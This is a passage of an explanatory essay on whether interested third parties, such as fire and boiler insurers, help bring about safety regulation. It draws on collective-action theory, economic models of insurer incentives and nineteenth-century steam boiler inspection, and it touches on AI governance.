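# Can interested third parties drive the regulation of hazardous technologies?

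## Who are interested third parties, and why might their support matter?

Rules that make a hazardous technology safer tend to benefit many people slightly, while their costs fall on a few producers. The producers therefore have good reason to organise against such rules, and the people the rules would protect mostly do nothing. An *interested third party* is an organisation that does not produce the hazardous technology but gains money when the hazard shrinks. A fire insurer, for example, makes no electrical wiring but pays when bad wiring burns down a building it covers. In principle, interested third parties could supply the organised support that safety rules lack. It is much less clear how often they have done so, and whether any could do it for artificial intelligence (AI).

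### Why the people a rule protects rarely organise

OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, part of an economics textbook, describes a hypothetical rule against air pollution that would cost ten large companies $8 million each ($80 million in all) and bring an average benefit of $10 to each of roughly 340 million Americans (about $3.4 billion). The benefits are more than forty times the costs. But each company has 800,000 times as much at stake as the average citizen, so the companies will probably lobby much harder.

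The economist Mancur Olson explained in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry that restates the theory of his 1965 book, why the citizens' numbers do not help them. A better law reaches everybody in the group it benefits, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member can *free ride*, that is, leave the others to pay. If a group has *n* identical members, each gets back only 1/*n* of whatever its own effort wins for the group. A member will therefore spend a dollar on lobbying only if that dollar wins the group more than *n* dollars. One of the ten companies needs its dollar to save the industry more than $10, while a citizen needs the same dollar to add more than $340 million to the national benefit, which no lobbyist can achieve.

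Large groups do sometimes organise, usually by using what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members who pay their share, such as the insurance and journals that professional associations offer. His remarks on unequal groups are more relevant to third parties. If one member has a far larger stake than the rest, it will pay for some collective action on its own, up to the point where spending another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return, and everyone else will benefit for free. Suppose that one company stood to gain $20 million of the $3.4 billion because it pays for some of the illness. It would have more at stake than any single polluter, and it could start lobbying without waiting for any citizens to join. But it would lobby less than the total benefit justifies, because it would consider only its own 0.6 per cent share, and the ten polluters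 together would still have four times as much at stake as the company.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this kind of reasoning into a typology that classifies policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) gives Wilson's names for the four combinations, and *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the politics to expect from each.

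| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: two organised sides bargain, and keep trying to renegotiate | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised industry |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries get their rule and keep it out of sight | Majoritarian politics: no group has a special reason to fight |

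Most safety rules fall in the entrepreneurial cell, so they need an outsider who can stir up voters. Melnick's example in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. An interested third party concentrates some of the benefit, which moves the rule some way towards ordinary bargaining between organised interests. Its support may matter most after the law has passed. Melnick recalls Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that public anger creates regulatory agencies but then fades, and the agencies come to terms with the industries they regulate. A company that loses money every year the hazard persists has a reason to keep watching.

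Regulation can still pass without the support of interested third parties. Gustavsson cites Wilson's own example of the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which passed despite the objections of well-organised businesses. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, even found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, although it could protect its interests where conflict was low or the European Parliament had a restricted role. Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, reviews the mixed evidence for theories like Olson's and accepts a modest version, in which small, easily organised groups have influence out of proportion to their size. Even this modest version is enough reason to study third parties.

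New technologies raise a further difficulty for Wilson's scheme. DeLong relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about how the scheme applies when, as is common, nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. An organisation that cannot tell whether it will lose has no clear interest to defend.

### Who counts, and who does not

Several other groups want or oppose the same rules. Victims are the people the technology injures. Campaigners want the rules for moral or political reasons, whether or not they profit from them. Regulators write and enforce the rules. Producers make the hazardous technology. A company whose version is safer than its rivals' still counts as a producer, even if strict rules would bring it customers.

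Wansley's list of groups that might profit from regulation is broader, and includes the safer firms inside an industry, companies that sell products to reduce risk, insurers, and lawyers. The safer firms are producers, so they are not third parties. Lawyers are an odd case, because they earn fees from *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and would lose work if the hazard went away. Insurers fit the definition well, and so do many makers of substitutes. The leading example in Wansley's article is a clean energy industry that lobbies for a carbon tax purely for profit. He argues that where a direct attempt at such a tax would fail, governments should build up the industry first and let it lobby for the tax.

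His title plays on *regulatory capture*, regulation bent to serve a private interest against the public one, which people tend to suspect whenever someone makes money from a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle gave a memorable example in his 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American laws closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had no legal competition that day. Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* states the claim more exactly, arguing that durable social regulation needs both groups, the Baptists to give politicians a respectable reason and the bootleggers to help pay for the politics.

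He added that the commercial partner cares about the details. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required all new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning exhaust gases, whether or not they burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did the interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because a station that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west.

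An interested third party closely resembles a bootlegger, but there is a difference. "Bootleggers want to limit competition, not intake," as Yandle puts it, so the bootlegger is content with a law that leaves people drinking as much as before. A fire insurer benefits from a rule only if it prevents fires. This makes the insurer a safer ally, though it may still prefer the rule that saves it the most money to the one that saves the most lives. A company that sells a substitute is more like the bootlegger.

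Commentators have already applied the theory to AI, but mainly to criticize producers. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied it to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI systems. The R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case about large developers and the safety advocates whose concerns give those developers cover. An insurer or a customer of those developers would have different motives, so the criticism does not automatically apply to them.

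### How a third party can bring about a rule

*Public regulation* means binding rules that a state makes and enforces. *Private regulation* means standards that one party imposes on another by contract, as when a customer writes safety requirements into its purchasing terms. Insurers have a particular reason to impose such standards because insurance creates *moral hazard*, meaning that people have a weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A third party can impose private rules on anyone who wants its money, but it needs the state to regulate everyone else. It has roughly four ways to get the state to act.

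The most obvious way third parties can influence regulation is to lobby for a law. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, counts as lobbying direct approaches to policymakers, campaigns aimed at public opinion, and attempts to affect who is chosen to make the decisions.

A party can also sue a regulator that has failed to act. Melnick thinks Congress would very probably never have considered its 1977 programme to stop clean air from deteriorating if the Sierra Club, a campaign group, had not won a remarkable court victory several years before. A company with a financial stake can sue too, and it often has more money for lawyers.

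A third party can also shape regulation more slowly, through private standards. It writes rules for its own customers, the rules spread, and a government that needs a code adopts the existing one, as happened with early electrical codes in the United States.

Finally, third parties can supply data and tests. The R Street Institute observes that lawmakers must rely on the AI industry's expertise because they lack the technical knowledge themselves. A third party with its own loss records or laboratory would give them another source of information.

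Private standards may not lead to public ones, however. The R Street Institute holds that public regulation tends to crowd out private governance, and it prefers private governance for AI. Private rules may delay public regulation if producers can cite their insurers' conditions as proof that no law is needed.

### What would count as driving a rule

A third party *drove* a rule if, without that party, the rule would have come later, been weaker, or not come at all. This comparison makes the claim testable. It is not enough that the party wanted the rule and the rule followed.

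Some firms gain from environmental regulation, Melnick writes, but only a few of these promote it, and fewer still get what they want. The best-known study of the scrubber case concluded that even there the coal interests could not have won without the environmentalists. Melnick sees bootleggers as usually the junior partners, who do not start the policy and cannot sustain it for long after the moral cause has lost its political power. This is a serious challenge to anyone who places hope in commercial allies. His examples, though, are mostly firms and regions looking for an edge over competitors, so we can learn less from them about organisations that were paying for the damage.

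Lobbying activity is weak evidence too. Dür points out that groups sometimes lobby to satisfy their own members, and that officials sometimes give a powerful group what it wants before it asks. A group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Animal Ask, an organisation that studies lobbying for animal welfare, notes in a review of the academic literature that groups are more likely to lobby when they already expect to succeed, so a simple count of successes can mislead. The review found only one study that isolated the effect of lobbying itself, and that study covered a single issue in a single setting.

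For historical cases, the most practical method is probably process-tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision step by step and checks rival explanations. For a safety rule, the researcher would check whether the party acted before a disaster or a campaign had put the rule on the agenda, and whether the final text followed the party's proposals. It also helps to look at similar industries where no such party acted. However, lobbying often happens in private, and Dür warns against treating a gap in the record as proof that nothing took place. Interviews do not reliably fill the gap, since lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate or play down their influence and officials like to deny that anyone influenced them. Many conclusions will therefore be probable rather than certain.

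### From electric wiring to AI

The question entered AI governance through *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It looked for lessons in the early regulation of electricity, which resembles AI in its huge range of harmless and dangerous uses. Borrowing from older technologies is common in this field, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear case alone. One finding that interested Clarke and Cooke was the influence of fire insurers. In 1881 New York's fire underwriters issued one of the earliest guides to safe electrical installation, which by this account became the foundation of many later state and federal codes, and insurers charged less for buildings that complied. Clarke and Cooke observed that most research on AI governance looked to governments or the AI industry,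 and suggested looking at neighbouring fields that might also have leverage.

Their post also supports a more cautious reading. It attributes the early safety rules mainly to public alarm after fatal accidents, and reports that the British Parliament turned to a society of engineers for rules to prevent electrical fires. Not every interested third party improved safety. Gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, exaggerated the dangers of electricity and urged people to return to gas lamps, which caused more fires and deaths. Thomas Edison, a producer, used the accidents to argue for a ban on the alternating current that his competitors sold. Neither Edison nor the gas companies held back their competitors for long, but in the short term they confused people about where the danger lay.

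Clarke and Cooke told readers to take all this "with a lot of salt". They had spent about two weeks on the research, neither had a background in history, and one of them thought it more likely than not that the post contained an important error. They wrote it in April 2022 and published it as a draft that December because they would never have published it otherwise. The post offers a hypothesis about insurers but only thin evidence that they made the difference.

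## When does an insurer profit from a safety rule?

Fire insurers helped write the early electrical codes, even though fewer fires could reduce demand for their insurance. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2020), in *(Non-)Insurance Markets, Loss Size Manipulation and Competition*, point out that people rarely insure against losing an umbrella because the loss is too small to be worth the trouble. An insurer that made losses from house fires that small would lose its fire insurance business.

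Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, use this paradox to criticise the industry. They argue that each insurer has a short-term interest in its own customers taking care, but that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in a world somewhat riskier than it should be. Insurers would not want unlimited risk, because people would then stop buying cover or give up the activity. The most striking example in the paper is the self-driving car. Avraham and Porat cite forecasts that it will cut fatal accidents by 90 per cent and shrink the industry's largest line of business by 60 per cent by 2050, and they report that insurers have tried to slow the technology down. They leave open whether insurers keep risks high on purpose.

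### When less harm means less profit

Cautious customers will pay more than their average loss to avoid uncertainty. If a loss of size *L* has a yearly chance *p*, the insurer pays out *pL* a year on average. By a standard approximation, a customer will pay an extra ½*rp*(1 − *p*)*L*², where *r* measures how much the customer dislikes risk. An insurer that can charge the most customers are willing to pay keeps this extra as profit.

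Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance of a $200,000 fire, and the owner would pay $2,600 for cover that costs the insurer $2,000 on average. If the chance of fire halves, the insurer's average cost falls to $1,000, but the owner would pay only about $1,300, so the insurer's profit falls from $600 to about $300. Schlesinger and Venezian (1990) found in a formal analysis, *Ex ante loss control by insurers*, that an insurer does not always gain from making losses less likely before it sells its policies. If it could change the size of losses, it would do best to shrink the small ones and enlarge the large ones.

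Hinloopen and Soetevent tested whether people would act on such an incentive. In their laboratory markets, five consumers each held €20 and had a 60 per cent chance of losing some or all of it, and the person playing the insurer decided how much was at risk. A lone insurer could have set the potential loss at zero, but on average it chose €16.44 and charged €11.59 for cover. When two insurers competed and everyone faced the same loss, the insurers' profits disappeared, but the potential loss still averaged €7.71. Real insurers cannot set the size of a hazard so directly. Hinloopen and Soetevent also acknowledge that hard evidence from real markets is difficult to find, because nobody can observe what losses would have been without the insurers.

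### Why an insurer may still want less harm

In the simplest case, an insurer profits because a safety rule takes effect after it has set its premium. If the rule makes fires less likely, the insurer keeps what it saves on claims until competition forces its prices down. Wansley gives this lag as a main reason to expect insurers to support regulation, since policies can run for a long time and insurers may not reset their premiums often.

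Lower losses also make cover cheaper, which attracts customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that if an insurer finds an inexpensive way to prevent losses, it can require customers to adopt it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs them, and take business from rivals. This gives an insurer more reason to set its own conditions than to seek a law, because a law lowers every insurer's costs at once. Only a firm that is unusually exposed to the hazard, or that anticipated the law and priced its policies accordingly, gains an advantage from it.

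Insurers care about how much their losses vary as well as how large they are on average. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that an insurer's capital limits how much risk it can take on, and that volatile losses force it to hold more capital in reserve. As an invented example, suppose that two kinds of policy each bring in $100 million a year and cost $100 million a year in claims on average. Claims on the first kind never exceed $110 million, while claims on the second are zero in nine years out of ten and $1 billion in the tenth. Because the worst year could come first, the insurer needs $10 million of capital to back the first kind and $900 million to back the second. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return, the second kind costs $89 million a year more to provide. A rule that made the worst year less bad could therefore be very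 valuable to the insurer, even if average claims hardly changed.

Avraham and Porat accept part of this argument. They doubt that insurers generally do much to prevent losses, but make an exception for extreme *correlated losses*, which hit many policyholders at once and can bankrupt an insurer.

A *mutual insurer*, which its policyholders own, avoids most of the paradox. If claims fall by $10 million, the owners get the money back through lower premiums, so they have little reason to mind that their insurer has shrunk. This is less simple if the owners are the firms that create the hazard, because they would also pay for the precautions.

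### What an insurer can do alone, and what needs a law

Insurers have many ways to reduce losses without help from the state. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe most of the tools below.

| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Pricing | Safer customers pay less, and premiums rise after claims |
| Deductibles | The customer pays the first part of any loss, and so still has a reason to be careful |
| Inspection and advice | The insurer's engineers visit a site, or a device in a car records how the customer drives |
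| Conditions | The insurer covers only customers who meet a safety code |
| Refusal | The insurer turns away the riskiest customers |
| Research | Insurers pay for crash tests, or for laboratories that simulate hurricanes |
| Lobbying | Insurers ask the state to make a precaution compulsory |

There is some evidence that these tools work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 per cent safer still. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that when a change in the law moved owners of fuel storage tanks from government clean-up funds to private insurance, accidents fell by more than 20 per cent. In Michigan alone, the change prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years. The tank study is good evidence that insurance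 priced by risk does better than a government fund, but it did not compare insurance with having no cover.

Insurers' most direct powers are to inspect sites and order specific precautions, but Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, finds that they do surprisingly little of either. He suggests that the law may discourage insurers, because in most American states an insurer that inspects a site carelessly can be liable to people who are later hurt there.

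A public rule can overcome several of these limits. If one insurer demands an expensive precaution, a customer can switch to a less demanding insurer. A law applies to every insurer's customers, so they can't avoid the precaution by switching. If the state also inspects, the insurer avoids both the expense of inspecting and the liability that Logue describes.

A law also covers people without insurance, whose carelessness can still cost an insurer money. Trout points out that making one house fire-resistant protects the houses around it. An insurer that covers a whole street receives all of this benefit and can afford to offer discounts for fire-resistant houses. An insurer that covers every fifth house receives only part of the benefit, and would gain from a building code that applied to the houses it doesn't insure.

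Public rules may be most useful to insurers that cannot price a hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue note, in a shorter version of their article published by the Cato Institute, that health insurers do not usually know which products their policyholders buy. These insurers therefore cannot reward people for choosing safer products, but a product safety standard would still reduce their claims.

Insurers can also influence public rules without lobbying for them. American property insurers rate how strict each community's building code is and how well it is enforced, and individual insurers may use the ratings to set their premiums. This gives a town with a poor rating a reason to improve its code. However, an insurer that is better than its rivals at judging safety may prefer to leave safety requirements to insurers, because a law would force its rivals' customers to take the same precautions and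 remove its advantage.

### A worked example

How much an insurer would pay for a safety rule depends on how quickly premiums fall after the rule takes effect. Suppose a rule saves insurers $1 billion a year in claims (all figures in this example are invented). When it takes effect, premiums still reflect the old losses. Competition then lowers them steadily, and after two years they have fallen by the full $1 billion a year. Over those two years, insurers save $2 billion in claims and keep half of it, or about $1 billion. After that, their customers get the whole saving.

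An insurer with 20 per cent of the market gains $200 million, and one with 1 per cent gains $10 million. Lobbying that raises the chance of the rule by five percentage points is therefore worth $10 million to the large insurer and $500,000 to the small one. As in Olson's unequal groups, the small insurer will probably leave the lobbying to the large one. Unless a trade association persuades the others to contribute, the large insurer will still spend much less than the $50 million that the same five points are worth to the whole industry. Wansley thinks insurers are unusually well placed to cooperate because their industry is concentrated and has long experience of politics. The industry spent more than $154 million on federal lobbying in 2013.

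But premiums are now permanently $1 billion a year lower. If insurers used to earn 5 cents of profit on each dollar of premium, they lose $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar a year for ever is worth $10 today, so the lost profit is worth about $500 million (ignoring the short delay before premiums fall fully), or half of the gain. If insurers earned more than about 10 cents on the dollar, the loss would exceed the gain.

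| Profit per dollar of premium | Future profit lost by the industry | Net gain to the industry | Net gain to an insurer with 20% | Value to that insurer of five points of lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| 10 cents | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cents | $1.5 billion | −$500 million | −$100 million | −$5 million |

In the bottom row the large insurer should be willing to pay up to $5 million to make the rule five points *less* likely.

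Let *S* be the yearly saving from a safety rule, *T* the number of years that premiums take to fall, *m* the profit margin and *d* the discount rate. Insurers keep *ST*/2 and lose *mS*/*d*, so they gain only if *T*/2 is greater than *m*/*d*. The size of the saving affects how much they gain or lose, but not which side they take. They are more likely to support a rule if premiums fall slowly, margins are thin or managers care mainly about the next few years.

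The weakest assumption is probably the two-year lag. Insurers usually know about a rule well before it takes effect, and if they renew policies every year, they may already have cut their prices by the time the savings arrive. *T* would then be close to zero, and so would the gain.

Other factors can reduce the insurer's loss. If cheaper cover brings in new customers, the market shrinks by less than $1 billion. If the rule frees capital that the insurer can use just as profitably elsewhere, the insurer recovers much of the lost profit. The calculation also differs for a mutual, because its owners benefit when premiums fall. An ordinary insurer loses most from a rule that eliminates the hazard, because it then loses the whole line of business. Wansley expects insurers to oppose such rules, although self-driving cars were the only practical example he could think of.

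### Does insurance reduce harm?

*Regulation by insurance* is the claim that insurers reduce harm, despite moral hazard, by pricing, inspecting and setting conditions. Ben-Shahar and Logue are leading defenders of it. They argue that insurers often have better information than governments, because insurers need data on risk to run their business. They also argue that insurers often have a better reason to use that information well, because insurers, unlike government agencies, lose money when they misjudge a risk. They say insurers sometimes give regulators the information and motivation they need to act, but accept that insurers' incentives will not always match society's.

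The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this is far too optimistic. They argue that insurance makes people less careful, and that deductibles and inspections mostly restore some of the lost care. Avraham and Porat summarise their evidence as showing that insurers have a negative net effect on loss prevention. Research on driving supports this. Trout cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance.

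Much of the disagreement comes from comparing insurance with different alternatives. A factory that gets an insurance discount for its sprinklers is probably safer than an insured factory that gets no discount, but it may not be safer than an uninsured factory whose owner would lose everything in a fire. Only a comparison with the uninsured factory can establish that insurance reduces harm, and the fuel-tank study does not make that comparison.

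Trout's 2025 article models when each side is right. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He states that he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

The model starts from the efficient level of care, where one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Insurers can improve on firms' care only if it is below this level, which can happen because of distortions such as overconfidence or the prospect of a government bailout. Insurance reduces care through moral hazard, and does so more when the *policy limit*, the most that the insurer will pay, is higher. It also increases care through the insurer's own efforts, which Trout calls the regulatory effect. Insurance reduces harm only if the regulatory effect is larger than the moral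 hazard.

The best-studied distortion affects *judgment-proof* firms, which could not pay for all the damage they might cause. A chemical plant with $50 million in assets might have a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $500 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the owners can expect to lose only $500,000, because they can lose at most $50 million. A safety system that costs $2 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected damage a year but save the owners only $250,000, so they would not install it.

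Now suppose the law requires the plant to insure against the full $500 million, and the insurer judges the risk accurately. The safety system reduces the yearly premium by $2.5 million, so the owners install it. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the system works, the premium stays the same. The owners then have even less reason to install it than they had without insurance, since the insurer will pay for the accident. Trout thinks a mandate is necessary here because the owners would not choose to buy cover against damages they could never be made to pay. He reports strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof firms take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

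Trout concludes that insurance can add least where the victims are a firm's own customers, who can often take their business elsewhere, and most for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He also expects insurers to try harder with large commercial clients than with households, and hardest when a single loss would be too large for them to wait and learn from experience. He draws these conclusions mainly from economic theory and does not estimate the size of the effects. His model helps identify what to look for in a particular industry, but it cannot predict the result. He also applies it to AI, where Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) take the sceptical side in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

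The dispute is about what insurers achieve through their own contracts. Insurers could be poor private regulators and still want public regulation. Suppose Abraham and Schwarcz are right that insurers can do little to make their customers more careful. Insurers would still have to pay the claims, and a law that reduced those claims would be more valuable to them because they could not get the same reduction in any other way.

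### Reducing liability instead of harm

An insurer can also save money by not paying for harm that has already happened. Avraham and Porat call this loss-shifting, and their plainest example is an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim. Loss-shifting is especially serious in liability insurance. A fire insurer normally pays when a building burns, whoever is to blame, but a liability insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible. Defeating a claim can therefore save a liability insurer as much as preventing the accident.

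Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He cites Shauhin Talesh (2015), who found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. According to Avraham and Porat, insurers of company directors often give no safety advice, because a director who knew about a risk may be more liable if something goes wrong.

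Insurers face the same choice in politics. In the worked example, a law that capped damages and so reduced insurers' payments by $1 billion a year would be worth as much to them as the safety rule, without preventing any accidents. It might also be easier to pass, since the producers of the hazard would support it. Avraham and Porat suspect that insurers' support for *tort reform* (laws that restrict injured people's ability to sue or the amount they can win) shifts losses onto victims and keeps risks high. Wansley advises against simply subsidising insurers to give them more political power, because they would be just as likely to use it to weaken the rules that protect policyholders. He would rather widen what insurance covers, for example by making it compulsory, so that insurers pay for more of the harm.

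Trout proposes leaving less room for argument about blame. In the 1910s American states began to make employers liable for injuries at work even if they had not been careless, so an insurer could no longer save money by arguing that the employer was not at fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers to workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout gives the insurers much of the credit, but technology was also improving in those years, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

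## What did boiler and fire insurers achieve?

Steam boilers are a better test of regulation by insurance than American workplaces, because several countries used much the same machine under different rules. A boiler is a closed metal vessel that uses the heat of a fire to turn water into steam under pressure. If its walls are too thin, corroded or overheated, it can burst with enough force to bring down a factory. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded explosions killed 710 people in Britain in the 1860s.

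### State standards in France, private inspection in Britain

The historian Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, compares how the two countries dealt with the danger. France acted early, when it had only about two hundred steam engines. In 1823 the interior minister, who had learned of explosions in Britain and the United States, banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government turned to the Academy of Sciences for a standard that would make the engines acceptable in cities. The Academy's commission proposed a safety valve that workers could not reach, and two plates of an alloy that would melt and release the steam if the boiler grew too hot. Mining engineers employed by the state checked these parts once a year. From 1828 a formula also fixed the minimum thickness of the boiler wall:

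*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick. The rule was meant to make new boilers strong enough to stay safe after years of wear.

This approach worked well for the design of new equipment. France also set standards for gasworks, and Fressoz finds that the first gasworks in Paris were far safer than those in London, where one company stored its gas in enormous sacks and another in old beer barrels. The standards did less to address wear. An engineering manual of 1830 criticized the rules for giving legal protection to owners who complied, even though most boiler accidents came from poor maintenance.

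Parliament first considered boiler explosions in 1817, when Britain already had thousands of boilers, and left the safety of industrial boilers to their owners. After a series of disasters, the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded what became the Manchester Steam Users Association in 1854. They wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", as Fairbairn put it. Members paid 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler, and the association inspected it and gave advice but paid nothing if it exploded. Fairbairn rejected insurance because he feared moral hazard.

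His customers disagreed. The association's chief engineer left in 1859 to found a company that combined inspection with insurance. By 1865 that company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never had as many as 2,000 under its care in the 1860s. Competitors followed, and in 1864 the association had to offer a financial guarantee of its own. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers.

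### What the owners were paying for

British insurers sent an engineer to each boiler five times a year and had the inside examined on one of those visits. A French mining engineer came once and looked only at the outside. He mostly checked that the compulsory devices were in place, while the British engineers recorded how corrosion was progressing and proposed repairs. Premiums depended mainly on the boiler's age.

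One company charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and only 3 shillings for insuring it. Bartrip notes that owners frequently took out a small policy, perhaps for £100, simply to get cheap inspection. If an insurer covered 10,000 boilers on these terms, and inspection cut explosions from six a year to two, it would save £400 in claims and collect £8,500 in inspection fees. So the company was really selling inspection, and the insurance worked as a guarantee that its engineers had done their job.

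Insurance was not a strong guarantee that a boiler was safe. Insurers had so little money at risk that they sometimes did not think a boiler worth inspecting, according to an 1879 newspaper that Bartrip cites.

### Did inspection prevent explosions?

In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain. Among the British boilers that insurers inspected, the rate was about 2 in 10,000. Fressoz attributes this gap to inspection, and credits the spread of inspection with much of the fall in British explosions from the 1870s.

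Part of the gap may reflect the kind of owner who bought insurance. A parliamentary committee heard in 1870 that firms which paid for inspection tended to have safety-conscious managers, who would have kept their boilers in good order anyway. Insurers were selective too. They could not shut down a dangerous boiler, but they could refuse to renew its policy, which removed it from their figures. Some of these boilers stayed in use, occasionally with disastrous results. An insurer could therefore have reported few explosions just by turning away bad boilers.

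We can partly check this by looking at what happened as insurance spread. Suppose insurers covered 20 per cent of boilers in the 1860s, which is about the most that Bartrip's evidence allows. If the national rate was 6 and the insured rate was 2, the uninsured rate must have been 7. If insurance then spread to half of all boilers, and inspection cut the risk of each newly insured boiler from 7 to 2, the national rate would fall to 4.5. If insurance merely attracted careful owners, the rate would stay at 6. The British rate for 1882–92 was 4.9, which fits the first explanation much better.

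But the French rate fell just as far. France had abolished the thickness rule and the annual state inspection in 1865 and relied increasingly on associations of boiler owners modelled on the one in Manchester. These associations inspected only about 30 per cent of French boilers even at the start of the twentieth century. Something else was probably making boilers safer in both countries. Bartrip lists several possible causes, including the switch from wrought iron to mild steel from 1865, better riveting and more careful managers.

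| 1882–92 | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Britain compared better with France on deaths than on explosions, with about half as many deaths for the same number of boilers. One possible reason is that the British figures include more minor explosions, because a law of 1882 defined boilers broadly and required owners to report every explosion, even harmless ones. If so, serious explosions had fallen further in Britain than in France.

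The 1860s comparison is also uncertain, because insurers knew how many boilers they covered but nobody had counted the rest. The national rate of 6 assumes that Britain had roughly 80,000 boilers, but witnesses in 1870 estimated between 100,000 and 200,000. Britain recorded about 48 explosions a year in the 1860s, so those estimates imply a national rate between 2.4 and 4.8. If the lower rate is right, insured boilers were hardly safer than the others, though unrecorded explosions would raise the national rate. Inspection probably prevented some explosions, since engineers regularly found corroded plates before they failed, but the gap between 2 and 6 probably exaggerates its effect.

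Germany's record is the best of the four, and owners' associations played a large part in its system. After a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery in 1865, owners in Baden set up a society to inspect and insure their boilers on the English model. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* reports that the society's success led the state to give up its own inspections. Around 1900, according to Meile der Innovationen, the German states began transferring their inspection duties to such associations. The transfer gave legal authority to Fairbairn's kind of organisation, which had failed commercially in Manchester. It also saved the states money and kept government officials out of the factories.

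### Why Hartford Steam Boiler made less difference

American boilers exploded about four times as often as British ones, although the United States had its own specialist insurer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, and its first president considered it "the first company in America devoted primarily to industrial safety", according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. By January 1888, its inspectors had examined 799,582 boilers (counting repeat visits) and found 522,873 defects, according to the engineering handbook *Steam*. Yet *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s.

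Fressoz writes that Hartford did not attract customers as the British insurers had. Price may be one reason. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, which Fitch wrote for the fiftieth anniversary of the business in America, reports that Hartford's founders set a minimum premium of $30 a year. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40. The British charge of 20 shillings a boiler was worth about $5 at the gold exchange rate. American customers were buying more cover for their money, but inspection still took about half of all premiums. Inspection cost most where boilers were small and far apart, because inspectors spent so much time travelling.

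Many of the most dangerous boilers were in places like that. Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, and Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* lists sawmills and other woodworking mills as the largest group, with 47. Many sawmills were deep in the forest and ran on poor machinery with little supervision. Fitch adds that their owners maintained their boilers poorly. The people who most needed an inspector faced the highest costs and were probably the least interested in having one. Voluntary insurance is unlikely to reach them at any price they would pay.

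Fitch also blames the American habit of "hustle" and the country's rapid industrial growth, and it is hard to say how much of the difference these explain.

Policy limits gave insurers less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 the proper average cover for one boiler. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and causing about $250,000 in property damage. A $5,000 policy would have paid for a fiftieth of that damage.

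### Which laws did boiler insurers want?

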